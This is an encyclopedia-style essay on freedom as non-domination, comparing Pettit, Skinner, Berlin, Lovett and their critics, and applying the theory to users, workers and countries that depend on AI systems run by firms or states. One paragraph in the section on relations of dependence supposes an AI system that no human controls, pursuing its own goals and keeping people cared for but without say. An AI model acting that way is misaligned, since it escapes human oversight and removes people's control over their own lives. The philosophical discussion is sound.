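# Freedom as non-domination and dependence on AI controlled by others

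## The republican idea of freedom and the ways people depend on AI

According to the political theory of freedom as non-domination, people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. Defenders of the theory call exposure to such power domination. The theory is also called republican freedom, after the Roman republic and its later admirers, and has nothing to do with any modern party. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner did most to revive it. For most of its history, people debated it with slaves, wives, workers and the subjects of kings in mind. Artificial intelligence raises the same question because many people now rely on AI systems that belong to a firm or a state, and some are subject to decisions by AI systems they never chose to use.

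### The slave of a kind master

Republicans usually start from a story about slavery. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a well-meaning master mostly leaves his slaves alone, though the law lets him treat them more or less as he likes, even whip them for fun. Republicans think it is plainly wrong to say that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, as they would if freedom were just the absence of interference. A slave who goes where he likes does so with the master's permission, which the master can withdraw whenever he wants.

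In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit calls the master's position standby control. The master does nothing, but he could step in at any time, so the slave gets his way only as long as the master's goodwill lasts. Pettit sees the same arrangement in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in a job where the employer can fire people at will. The husband has this control even if he is gentle, or wishes he did not have the power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government, but lets them say what they please at election time. A worker who then speaks up has what Pettit calls latitude, but still lacks liberty.

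According to Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002), the seventeenth-century writers who argued this way thought that living at someone's mercy, and knowing it, already takes freedom away. He rejects the reading that they were concerned with the risk to the slave if the master's mood changed. Pettit does not require that people know they are at someone's mercy. In his view, someone who finds out only afterwards that another person had such power over them was dominated all along. The difference matters for AI because few users have a clear idea of what the company behind a chatbot can do.

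### Freedom as non-interference

Skinner says it is very hard to find a clear statement of the rival view before Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* of 1651. Hobbes imagined two men who cannot leave a room, one held by walls or chains and the other kept in bed by sickness. He thought only the first man was unfree, because the second lacked the ability to leave. For Hobbes, a free man is therefore someone who is not hindered from doing what he wants and is able to do. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, concluded that every coercive law takes away some liberty, however good the law may be.

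The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. On the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, its editor calls the lecture the most discussed and most contested of Berlin's texts. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished "negative" from "positive" freedom. A person's negative freedom is the area in which they can act without obstruction from other people. Positive freedom is the wish to be one's own master, and it concerns who governs. Berlin distrusted the idea of positive freedom because rulers had so often bullied people while claiming to speak for their "real" selves.

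Berlin accepted that, if the questions are kept apart, a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, while a democracy might leave its citizens a narrow one. He concluded that there is "no necessary connexion between individual liberty and democratic rule". His despot is like the kind master, but with power over a whole country. Republicans find it absurd to call the subjects of such a ruler free, but Berlin accepted that they could be.

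Pettit thinks Berlin was right to reject Hobbes's view that a hindrance counts only when it blocks what a person wants to do. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin required that every option be open, including those the person doesn't intend to take. Pettit agrees, but adds that no one else may have the power to close an option at will. The table compares the three views.

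| View | What makes a choice unfree | Which option has to be affected | Choices of a slave whose master leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | An external obstacle, human or natural, that prevents the action | The one the person wants | Free |
| Berlin | Interference by other people | Any of them | Free |
| Republicans | Another agent's power to interfere at will | Any of them | Unfree |

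The table makes Berlin look more consistent than he was. He speaks of "deliberate" interference in one place, but soon afterwards he also counts people who frustrate others' wishes without intending to.

Republicans also disagree with Bentham about law. A law that stops employers from sacking people for their opinions restricts the employers, and Bentham counts that as a loss of liberty, though perhaps a worthwhile one. Republicans see the same law as part of what makes the workers free. Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that a person can still have the standing of a free person when someone restricts a particular choice, and can lack it even when nobody restricts anything.

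### How the Roman idea came back

Skinner traced the older view to Roman law. The *Digest*, a collection of Roman legal writings, divides all people into the free and the slaves, and defines a slave as someone subject to the dominion of another, whereas a free citizen is in his own power. Roman historians applied this idea to politics, and translators put Tacitus, Livy and Sallust into English between 1591 and 1608, in time for Parliament's quarrels with the Stuart kings. Members of Parliament complained about particular arrests and forced loans, but Skinner shows that the king's claim to a discretionary power troubled them more, because rights that a king can cancel when he likes are only favours. By his account, this understanding of liberty was widely shared until the late eighteenth century, when the American and French revolutionaries used it to demand equality and conservatives in Britain,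 frightened by this, promoted the rival definition. Other historians attribute the change to the growth of commerce. Pettit turned the recovered idea into a systematic theory of what laws and governments should do, above all in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, and Skinner credits him with most of the revival.

The two do not agree on everything. Skinner prefers to speak of liberty as independence, because the early writers seldom talked of non-domination and few thought of themselves as republicans. He also reports that some critics deny there are two distinct views, while others call the ideal elitist because in practice only a small group of men enjoyed it. Skinner answers the second group by noting that Mary Wollstonecraft used the ideal to argue for the equality of women.

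He accepts one criticism, that some writers badly understated the horror of actual slavery by calling anybody under another's power a slave. Nobody who pays for a chatbot is in the position of a slave, and republicans need not claim otherwise, because Pettit treats domination in a choice as a matter of degree. The example of the master is meant to show that kindness does not remove power, but it doesn't establish how much power a software company has.

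### Interference, basic liberties and the eyeball test

Pettit uses "interference" to cover more than force. A person interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A fine on protest marches, for example, replaces the option of marching for free with that of marching and paying a fine. Lying to someone about what a choice involves is misrepresentation, and so is manipulating how they see it. An offer that one can refuse is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

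Republicans concentrate on the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to live as equals in their society and that its law should secure for everyone. Pettit's examples include speech, religion, association, movement, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes can't be one, though travelling under a highway code can. The list also changes with technology, and a Roman's would seem short today. Some uses of AI may come to belong on it, depending partly on how hard ordinary life becomes without them.

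Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how secure these liberties must be. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. Pettit specifies "good reason" because a timid person may cringe before someone harmless, and a defiant person may stare down someone dangerous. The test does not require equal wealth, and it tolerates small vulnerabilities. It is imprecise, since Pettit relies on local standards to determine what counts as a good reason. It also does not transfer easily to a customer and a corporation, because it is built around two people face to face.

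Republicans distinguish private domination (*dominium*), by other people and by bodies such as companies and churches, from public domination (*imperium*), by the state. A society needs the state to protect people against private domination, but a state strong enough to do that is strong enough to dominate them itself. Pettit's solution is to keep the state and put its power under control that citizens share equally. Republicans still disagree about when a power counts as uncontrolled, but they agree that its holder's goodwill is not a form of control.

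### Hosted and open-weight models

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. With a hosted model, a firm or public body, called the provider, stores these numbers, runs the model on its servers, and sets the terms of its use. Users send requests to those servers and receive answers, but they never have a copy of the model.

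This arrangement gives the provider the power to open or close accounts, raise the price, and move features into a more expensive plan. The provider can change how the model behaves by training it further, filtering its answers, or adding instructions that the user does not see. It can retire a version that someone has built their work around. It can also read what people type, unless it has designed the service to prevent this.

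Several of these fit Pettit's list of interferences fairly well. Closing an account removes an option, raising a price replaces an option with a more expensive one, and secretly slanting an answer misrepresents the user's options. But the technical ability to do these things doesn't by itself show that a provider dominates its users. Contracts, privacy law and competitors may all deter a provider from using a power, and a provider that would face serious penalties or losses for using it does not hold it at will.

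Many people are in this position. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. That figure is the company's own count, is now a year old, and measures use rather than dependence. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily stop using it, but a small firm that has rebuilt its customer service around one provider's model may lose a great deal by leaving. A person's exit cost is what they would lose by moving to the best available alternative.

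The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Once a hospital has its own copy, the developer has no technical means of switching it off, raising the price, changing its answers or reading the patients' notes. But the developer decided how to train the model and may choose not to release the next one. Large models also need expensive hardware, which many users rent. A person who uses an open-weight model through a rented server again depends on a host, but that host is easier to replace because other companies can run the same model.

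### Four relations of dependence

The most familiar relation is between a user and a firm. The user has chosen the service and could in principle leave, while the firm holds the powers described above. An interviewer for the Stanford Humanities Center suggested to Skinner that the "silent power" he writes about now belongs to technology corporations as well as to states. The phrase fits a provider that could interfere with its customers but doesn't. Whether those customers are dominated depends largely on what they could do if the firm's attitude changed.

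Other people have AI applied to them, as when a bank uses a model to sort loan applications or an employer uses one to run a warehouse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) mentions warehouse and delivery workers managed by algorithms that assign work, cut the hours of people who fall short, and can dismiss them. Such workers typically have no way to contest the outcome. They are not the AI provider's customers, so they cannot switch providers, and it is primarily the employer using the system who has power over them. When a public agency uses AI to judge people, the concern is public domination.

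Countries can also depend on AI controlled by others. If a country's government and businesses run on models hosted abroad, a foreign firm, or the state whose laws bind that firm, may be able to cut them off. Republicans have thought about the dependence of peoples from the start. Skinner quotes Livy, in the English translation of 1600, on a people with true liberty, which "dependeth not upon the will and pleasure of others". Read strictly, that standard would rule out nearly all trade. Pettit asks only for an international order in which peoples do not dominate one another, which does not require self-sufficiency.

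The last relation is between people and an AI system that no human controls. It is uncertain whether the word "domination" even applies here. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so bad weather can ruin a farmer's harvest without dominating the farmer. Some of his critics think that laws, markets and social norms can also dominate, even when no agent directs them. An AI system that pursued its own goals would differ from both the weather and a market, and whether it could dominate people would depend largely on whether it counts as an agent. If it does, it could be an extreme case of the kind master, because it might look after people as well as a good owner looks after a pet and still leave them no say in whether the care continued.

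## What exactly counts as domination

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit defined domination by three conditions: one agent is able to interfere with another's choices, it can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and the choices are ones the other is "in a position to make". Republicans have since argued over almost every part of this definition, and Pettit has revised some of it himself. The employer from his example, who could sack a worker for speaking out but doesn't, is useful for comparing the versions because the case is so ordinary.

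### The definition of 1997

Pettit describes a choice by its options, which must exclude one another, cover every possibility and be up to the person choosing. At election time the worker can speak for the government, speak against it or say nothing. How finely to divide the options depends on what people care about. Pettit treats sending a newspaper a letter and sending it an email as one option, provided the writer doesn't mind which she sends. An employer who blocked her email but left her free to post the letter would not have removed an option.

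The phrase "in a position to make" limits the definition to choices within a person's capacity. In Pettit's view, we can ask who controls a choice only if the person could otherwise make it. If the worker is too ill to speak, she lacks the ability, so we can't yet ask whether her employer leaves her free to speak.

The employer can interfere with the worker because he can dismiss her. He can't stop her from criticising the government, but he can make losing her job a consequence of doing so, which makes it a different option for anyone who needs the job. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, count only prevention as interference. They can still agree that the worker has lost something, because the employer can prevent her from both speaking and keeping her job.

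Interference also has to be more or less intentional. In a passage that McBride (2015) quotes in *Freedom as non-domination*, Pettit argued that if accidental obstacles counted, we could no longer distinguish between protecting people from bad luck and protecting them from what others may try to do to them. A worker loses her job whether her employer goes bankrupt or sacks her, but an employer who goes bankrupt hasn't interfered with her speech.

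The remaining phrase, "on an arbitrary basis", has caused most of the trouble. In 1997 Pettit held that interference stops being arbitrary insofar as it is "forced to track" the interests and ideas of the person interfered with. This differs from ordinary English, in which an arbitrary decision is a capricious or unreasonable one. The word "forced" matters because an employer who happens to care about his staff may track their interests very well even though nothing makes him do it. A law against unfair dismissal, enforced by a tribunal, could make him do it.

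### From interests to control

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit stopped relying on the word "arbitrary" and defined domination as exposure to uncontrolled interference. According to McBride, Pettit made the change because "arbitrary" suggests the opposite of "rule-governed", but a government could discriminate against a minority by following a strict rule, and the consistency would not make the minority any freer. Another objection, from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, was that a test of tracking interests would not count a benevolent dictator as dominating people if his laws served their interests, even though they had no part in making or contesting those laws.

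Both of Pettit's tests count a merely well-meaning dictator as dominating, but they disagree about a more constrained case. Suppose a trustee manages a woman's money and can block any payment she tries to make. The trustee blocks only payments that go against interests she recognises, such as saving for a house, and a panel of auditors immediately replaces any trustee who blocks anything else. She has no say over who sits on the panel. The trustee's power is not arbitrary by the 1997 test, because the auditors force the trustee to track her interests, but it is domination by the 2012 test, because she controls neither the trustee nor the auditors. Without the auditors, only the trustee's good intentions would protect her, and both tests would count the power as domination.

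Pettit could partly resist the first verdict by pointing to his early wording. It required power to track a person's ideas as well as her interests, and one of this woman's ideas may be that she should run her own finances. He later explained that the relevant interests are those people avow or would readily avow, not whatever an expert thinks is good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he already thought in 1997 that we could find out whether a power was arbitrary only through public discussion in which people speak for themselves. So the change in 2012 was smaller than the new vocabulary makes it seem, but it removed any doubt about the perfect paternalist.

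If a regulator forced an AI provider to serve its users' interests, that might be enough to prevent domination under the 1997 test. Under the 2012 test, the users would also need a share of control over the regulator, as they might have if it answered to a government they elect.

Control is harder to explain. Pettit's examples include a neighbour who holds the key to someone's liquor cabinet and returns it because the relationship matters to him, and a government that responds to its citizens because it fears a revolt. Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, ask what happens if the neighbour stops caring, or if the government decides its citizens are too timid to revolt. The neighbour example does look weak, since it makes control depend on the keyholder's attitude, the kind of dependence republicans complain about. The revolt example holds up better because the government's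 fear is a response to something the citizens could do, even if the government might misjudge them.

Control also has to work differently in private and public life. A worker does not need to control her employer directly, because the law can protect her from him. But the state makes the law, and citizens can't leave control of the state to a supreme court without exposing themselves to the judges' uncontrolled power. McBride concludes that Pettit's theory now depends on a people governing itself, an ideal that Pettit had treated as a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the difficulty that hardly any individual citizen meaningfully controls a modern state. One could reply that each citizen needs only a fair share of control, but deciding what is fair requires a moral judgement, and Pettit wants to identify domination without first making one.

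He repeats this point in his seminar draft of September 2026. "Arbitrary", where republicans still use it, is descriptive and means roughly "unchecked". Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. An employer who can dismiss people at will has unchecked power, even if he would only ever dismiss them for excellent reasons. Critics who confuse the two phrases wrongly conclude that we must know what is just before we can say who is free.

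### Whether rules are enough

Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has often written with Pettit, departs from the usual republican reading in *What counts as arbitrary power?*. His early account of domination also has three conditions. One person must depend on a social relationship with another, meaning that leaving it would bring hardship. The other must have more power within it, and no effective rules must constrain how they use that power. Lovett's standard is that power must be "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned. This standard does not require that the people affected have any say in the rules.

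Lovett defends the standard with an imagined society in which one group has gained most of the power and uses it on the others without restraint. The weaker groups can't challenge this directly, so they ask only for the powerful group's privileges to be written down and enforced impartially by independent judges. The powerful group agrees because the rules will still favour it. He thinks the weaker groups are better off, because they now know what the powerful group may do to them and can plan around it.

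At that stage he allowed that regimes like Jim Crow in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might stop dominating people if officials strictly followed explicit rules, though the regimes would remain oppressive for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by the philosopher Christopher McCammon, explains why this is only partly right. If a society lets one man put another in the stocks but not whip him, the first man no longer decides alone what happens to the second. But if only the first man's group wrote the rule, the group as a whole still decides alone. Such rules reduce the power of individuals but may strengthen the power of their group.

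Arnold and Harris press the objection with the example of a public rule that requires a school to expel minority students. On Lovett's account, this constraint removes domination. Lovett could reply that the rule is plainly unfair, but that domination is only one evil among several. Arnold and Harris answer that most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so calling a rule non-dominating is high praise, which this rule doesn't deserve.

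They accept Pettit's original view that power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those subject to it. They don't think people need to control power to avoid being dominated by it. If Swedish laws effectively protected the interests of someone with no vote in Sweden, they argue, that person would not need to rely on the generosity of Swedish lawmakers, because the laws would forbid officials to interfere arbitrarily. They don't think control is sufficient either, since a government whose citizens all have a vote can still pass laws that dominate some of them. Lovett replies that a theory based on interests makes the idea of domination unnecessary, because we would only need to find out what the common good is and pursue it. People also disagree about the common good, and those who lose the argument will feel that someone else's will has been imposed on them.

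The three readings can be compared by giving the employer different constraints.

| Case | Forced to track interests (Pettit in 1997, Arnold and Harris) | Controlled by those affected (Pettit since 2012) | Constrained by effective public rules (Lovett's early account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer can dismiss a worker at will | Domination | Domination | Domination |
| A published rule requires him to dismiss anyone who criticises the government, and independent judges enforce it | Domination | Domination | Little or none |
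| A trustee serves a woman's interests under auditors she can't influence | None | Domination | None, if the auditors enforce a known rule |

The democratic and procedural readings differ on the middle row. Under the rule, the worker knows exactly what to expect and no manager can punish her on a whim, but she had no part in making the rule and can't change it. Software makes this combination easier to produce. For example, a bank could publish the rule its model uses to score loan applications and apply it identically to everyone. That would come close to satisfying Lovett's early standard, but applicants with no say in the rule and no way to challenge it would still lack control in Pettit's sense. Pettit's reading seems better for judging AI, because consistency is often the easiest thing for a powerful organisation to offer. But Lovett is right that a worker under known rules is usually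 better off than one who has to guess.

By 2022, Lovett had changed his account, holding that any sort of public constraint on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices might help to reduce domination. He also dropped the requirement of unequal power, after the philosopher Andreas Schmidt described two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other at any moment. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. One might reply that each man's power checks the other's because, as MacRae explains in *Does domination require unequal power?*, someone with equal power can make credible threats to retaliate. But such a threat does little to protect a man who can be killed before he shoots back. MacRae thinks the gunslingers do depend on each other's arbitrary will, but that this isn't domination, because the complaint against masters and tyrants was always about unequal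 status.

### What the holder of power must know

Someone can have the means to interfere without realising it. On McBride's reading, Pettit required in 1997 that domination be common knowledge, meaning that both the powerful and the people in their power know about the power, and each side knows that the other knows. McBride objects that this excludes people who learn that they were in someone's power only when that person uses it.

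In the 2026 draft, only the person who holds the power has to know about it for there to be domination. Pettit argues that someone who is unaware of their means of interfering can't use them at will, so they have a material power of interfering but not, strictly, a power of interference. If the law allows employers to dismiss people for their politics, but one employer believes such dismissals are illegal, he has only the material power. Once he learns the law, he dominates his staff, whether or not any of them know about it.

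Pettit applies the same condition to groups. In his example, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each customer knows that the rest would back up anyone who taunted the newcomer or ordered them to leave. If the customers are just as hostile but none of them knows that the rest would join in, Pettit thinks the group does not yet dominate anyone. His critic Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the real evil is social inferiority, replies that people who have this kind of power are likely to discover it. Pettit agrees, but says this shows only that domination is likely to begin.

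The condition has the awkward consequence that the worker becomes dominated when her mistaken employer reads the law, even though her contract and legal protection stay the same. An AI provider could likewise come to dominate its users by discovering that the data it already holds reveal which of them are ill. Pettit can say that the users had reason to worry beforehand, in proportion to how likely the discovery was. That seems reasonable, but it means that people who want to prevent domination should be concerned with what organisations could find out as well as what they know. It is also unclear whether a company knows of a capability that one engineer has noticed and the directors have not.

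### When a person is dominated, and not just a choice

Without a further limit, the definition would cover many trivial powers. For example, anyone who reaches a café first can take the last seat, and so has some power over whether the next customer sits down. Theorists call this the problem of "cheap domination". If domination is everywhere, there is little point in complaining about it.

Pettit distinguishes the domination of a choice from the domination of a person. He accepts that any dominated choice may be bad to some extent, but holds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it leaves someone's basic liberties insecure. Elsewhere he says that the security a free person needs has both breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of choices that a society protects for everyone, and depth is how well it safeguards them. The protected choices must be ones that everyone can exercise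 at once and that keep their appeal when many people do. If everybody at a meeting could address it whenever they liked, nobody would enjoy doing so, so the protected liberty is to speak under rules of order.

The employer's power reaches political speech, which is a basic liberty on any plausible list, so the remaining question is how well the worker is protected. Pettit says that law can provide impunity, protection and recourse. A constitutional right to free speech may give the worker impunity, meaning that the state won't prosecute her for criticising it. She also needs protection from people who would punish her in other ways, and recourse if they do it anyway. If she can criticise the government without going to prison, but can lose her job for it and has no tribunal to go to, she has only impunity.

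The security must be adequate but need not be absolute. The law can ignore forms of interference that carry trivial penalties. Pettit also accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may sometimes clearly be enough to keep powerful people from using their power. The law must define the basic liberties, he says, but it need not defend every one in every case. Relying on social pressure is different from relying on the employer's goodwill, because the pressure comes from other people. If firing an employee for her opinions would set off a boycott that the firm couldn't survive, she might be secure without a statute.

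Still, it would be hard to show that such pressure is enough. Public anger protects popular opinions better than unpopular ones, and the worker most in need of protection is probably the one whose views her neighbours also dislike. An AI company that says it would never dare to mistreat its users, because of the damage to its reputation, may likewise be right only about its famous users.

### Degrees of domination

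William Paley complained in 1785 that republicans made freedom an all-or-nothing matter. To answer this kind of criticism, Pettit names five ways domination of a single choice can vary. Whoever holds the power may find interfering more or less agreeable. The power may last for years or depend on a lucky opportunity. The holder may use it or leave it unused. The holder may be able to remove an option, attach a heavier or lighter penalty to it, or only misrepresent it. Finally, interfering may be more or less difficult or dangerous.

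Reforms usually reduce domination by making interference more difficult or risky for the person with power. An employer who can dismiss a worker with a text message dominates her more than one who must give written reasons, pay compensation and risk losing in court. Laws and fines don't make dismissal impossible, but at some point they make it so difficult and risky that the employer can no longer be said to do it at will. Domination also depends on the kind of interference. An employer who could only withhold a parking space would have much less power over a worker's speech than one who could end her career.

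Pettit's 2024 list surprisingly includes how congenial the holder finds interference. If an employer dominates his workers less because he would hate to sack anyone, then his kindness seems to count, but republicans have always denied that a kind master makes his slaves freer. Pettit could rely on a narrower view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2012 that an inner obstacle reduces domination only if it disables the holder, as a deep neurosis might. On that view, mere reluctance should make no difference, and the 2024 list would need to be read as counting a dislike of interference only when it is disabling.

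The degree of domination also depends on how many of a person's choices someone else has the power to interfere with. An employer who can punish only a worker's political speech dominates her less than one who also owns her house and runs the only shop in town. Likewise, an AI provider that can affect only someone's hobby dominates them less than one they depend on for work, correspondence and medical advice.

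There is no agreed way to combine all this into a single figure. It isn't obvious whether a lasting power to impose small fines is worse than a brief power to inflict a serious injury. Partly for this reason, Pettit defines a free person by a status that people can share equally, rather than by a score above a certain total. His criterion for this status is the eyeball test, and two people can both have the status even if the details of their choices differ. The test works well for a worker who can be fired at will and for one with strong legal protection, but it helps less with the many workers in between.

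### A mugger and a storm

The employer can be compared with a mugger who stops someone in an empty street. The mugger knows he can take the victim's money or let them go, and nothing on the spot prevents him from doing as he likes. Pettit therefore counts him as dominating the victim, even if the mugger otherwise has little power and his advantage lasts only a few minutes.

The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke disagrees. She imagines that the mugger has just escaped from slavery in the American South and that his victim is an elderly slaveholder. The mugger may be able to beat the slaveholder to death, but the law treats the mugger as property and any white passer-by could hand him back. Gädeke thinks that his knife gives him only an opportunistic capacity to interfere, and that he remains the dominated party throughout, because domination depends on the norms and laws that give people unequal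 standing.

Pettit's distinction between choices and persons removes part of the disagreement. He accepts that free persons can differ in how much crime they suffer, as long as they all stand to benefit equally from the system that protects them. The mugger dominates his victim's choices for a few minutes, but the victim can keep the status of a free person if the police would pursue the case as seriously as anyone else's. Since the slaveholder has that protection and the escaped man does not, Pettit and Gädeke can both say that the escaped man is the one who lacks freedom in the way that counts most, though Gädeke would still deny that the escaped man dominates anybody.

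A mild-mannered employer can be a more serious case of domination than a violent mugger. The employer's interference is less frightening, but his power lasts as long as the job does, the law gives it to him, and he commits no offence by using it.

A storm can do more damage than either. If it washes away the only bridge, the worker can't get to the political meeting at all, however brave she is or however much she has saved. But the storm reduces what she can do without making her subject to anyone. It has no will, so she never needed its permission to attend, and there is nobody whose power could be checked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complaint of domination is always against other people.

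It may still put her in someone's power. If only one neighbour owns a boat, he can now decide who attends the meeting, and he will dominate the people on her side of the river unless something constrains him. Pettit gives the less dramatic example of a new technology making people's hard-earned skills redundant. This can happen without anyone intending it, and losing the value of a skill is not itself domination. But people who have lost their living may have to accept contracts that place them under someone else's control, and Pettit thinks the state should give them enough resources to refuse.

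## Whether power that is never used makes people unfree

Under the republican definition, an employer who can sack people at will dominates his staff even if he never sacks anyone. Many philosophers who share the republicans' dislike of masters think this goes too far. Some say a power matters only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. Others say the definition, applied consistently, implies that everyone is always unfree.

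### The probability of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that how free people are depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, summarises this criticism of republican freedom, though his own objection is different. Carter and Kramer count only prevention as interference, but people plan ahead, so they care how likely others are to prevent them from doing something in the coming months or years. A master's power usually raises that likelihood, so his slaves have less freedom even on the days when he leaves them alone. If his power reduces their freedom only by making interference more likely, then a measure of expected interference already covers everything valuable in republican freedom, including the assurance it gives.

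An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. A small translation bureau does nearly all its work with a hosted model and can choose between two providers, Alder and Birch. Either could close the bureau's account at any moment, for any reason, without notice or penalty. Switching providers would cost the bureau €50,000 in either case. The chance that the account will be closed in a given year is 20% with Alder, whose managers are quarrelsome, and 0.1% with Birch, whose managers are easy-going.

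If these chances stay the same from year to year, the bureau has about a 33% chance of keeping an account with Alder for five years, and a 99.5% chance with Birch. Its expected loss is €10,000 a year with Alder and €50 with Birch. On the probability view, the bureau is much less free with Alder than with Birch, where it is almost as free as if nobody could close the account.

Republicans think both providers dominate the bureau, because both can cut it off at will. Republicans can still advise it to choose Birch. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that a kind master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, but hold that both are dominated in the same sense. They also deny that republicans ignore probability. They think the probability that matters is a person's chance of escaping interference if the powerful party wanted to interfere, however unlikely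 it is to want to.

The chance of losing the account is the chance that the provider turns against the bureau, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds in cutting the bureau off:

P(cut off) = P(turns hostile) × P(cut off, given that it is hostile)

On the probability view, the product matters, while republicans care mainly about the second factor. A third provider, Cedar, shows how the two views differ. Its managers are as quarrelsome as Alder's, but the law requires them to give a good reason for closing an account, and a tribunal blocks 199 out of 200 attempts.

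| Provider | Yearly chance that it turns hostile | Chance that it then succeeds | Yearly chance of losing the account | Probability view | Republican view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20% | 100% | 20% | Much less free | Dominated |
| Birch | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | Almost fully free | Dominated |
| Cedar | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | Almost fully free | Little or no domination |

The bureau is equally safe with Birch or Cedar, but republicans think it is free only with Cedar, because with Birch its safety depends on the managers' mood.

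Carter and Kramer would count the possibility that the mood at Birch changes, or that a worse company buys it, as a loss of freedom, because it raises the real chance of losing the account above 0.1%. They would also count it as a loss if Birch were lenient only towards customers who flattered it, since the bureau could no longer both criticise Birch and keep its account.

To isolate the disagreement, we have to suppose that the probability of interference is close to zero and will stay there however the bureau behaves. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but keeps to himself. Kramer grants that the giant dominates his neighbours, but denies that he makes them less free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit answers that people in someone's power have two separate grounds for concern, the chance of interference and the fact that they are under that person's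 power. The second remains however small the chance becomes.

Carter and Kramer need not accept that the second concern is about freedom. Simpson compares the sentences "She will not interfere, but she could" and "She could interfere, but she will not". Both describe the same facts, but the first makes the republican conclusion sound right and the second makes the opposite sound right. He worries that the debate could become a standoff over the word "freedom".

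The two views still differ in practice. If the law gave Birch's customers the protection that Cedar's have, the bureau's expected loss would fall from €50 a year to 25 cents. On the probability view, that reduction hardly justifies a tribunal. Republicans would want the tribunal anyway, provided the service mattered enough to the bureau's basic liberties. In most real cases the two sides would probably agree, because customers can rarely tell a provider with a 0.1% chance of turning on them from one with a 5% chance, and a legal guarantee is easier to check than a manager's character.

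Some republicans give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, writes about members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. She describes republican unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. In her view, whether someone is unfree can sometimes depend on what they are warranted in believing about how likely that interference is. This brings her closer to Carter and Kramer, though she still requires the interference to be arbitrary.

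### A people strong enough to check its government

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible even on its own terms. To stop the state from dominating its citizens, Pettit relies on the people themselves, who keep a government in check by being ready to resist it with votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution. Simpson thinks this solution defeats the theory, for the following reasons:

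1. A person is free only if something other than the goodwill or conscience of others stops them from interfering at will.
2. The state can stop private individuals from interfering, but it can also interfere with anyone itself.
3. Only the people can stop the state, and they can do so only by acting together.
4. The people have this power even when they have not yet organised themselves to use it.
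5. So other collections of people who could act together also have the power to do what they could do together.
6. Everyone lives among people who could together overpower them, and in the end only self-restraint stops those people from doing so.

It follows that everyone is dominated, by the state if the people lack this joint power and by their fellow citizens if they have it.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that people can hold a power together before they have organised. Simpson supports it with an example of Pettit's, in which holidaymakers on a beach form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. None of them could rescue the swimmer alone, but if somebody shouts "Can we save him?" before the chain has formed, it would be wrong to answer no. Simpson calls such a collection of people a team. Unlike a company, a team has no settled way of forming opinions and plans, but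 its members can act on a shared intention.

Simpson then imagines three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, the first master wants to attack the slave and the other two refuse to help. Simpson thinks the slave is clearly dominated, because he will be attacked as soon as either of the others agrees to help. In a second version, all three masters are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is dominated here too, since he still has reason to keep his masters happy, and republicans have always treated the need to ingratiate oneself as a sign of unfreedom.

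A test that Kolodny suggested on behalf of republicans would give a different result in the second version. Under this test, one agent has power over another if it could interfere by deciding to, with everyone else's will unchanged. When all three masters are kind, none of them could interfere just by changing his own mind, so none of them dominates the slave. Simpson objects that, by the same test, nobody on the beach could rescue the swimmer and no citizen could check the state. He adds a test for groups, in which we imagine that every member decides to act together. By that test, the kind masters have power over the slave, just as the people have power over the government.

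Simpson also gives a more realistic case, in which a Dalit man, a member of the group once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, people have lynched Dalits for doing this. Suppose that everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, and the man now draws his water without a thought of danger. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed. If goodwill never makes anyone free, Simpson says, the man is still unfree. Simpson finds that conclusion unacceptable, so he rejects the premise. In his view, freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, as many older republicans believed.

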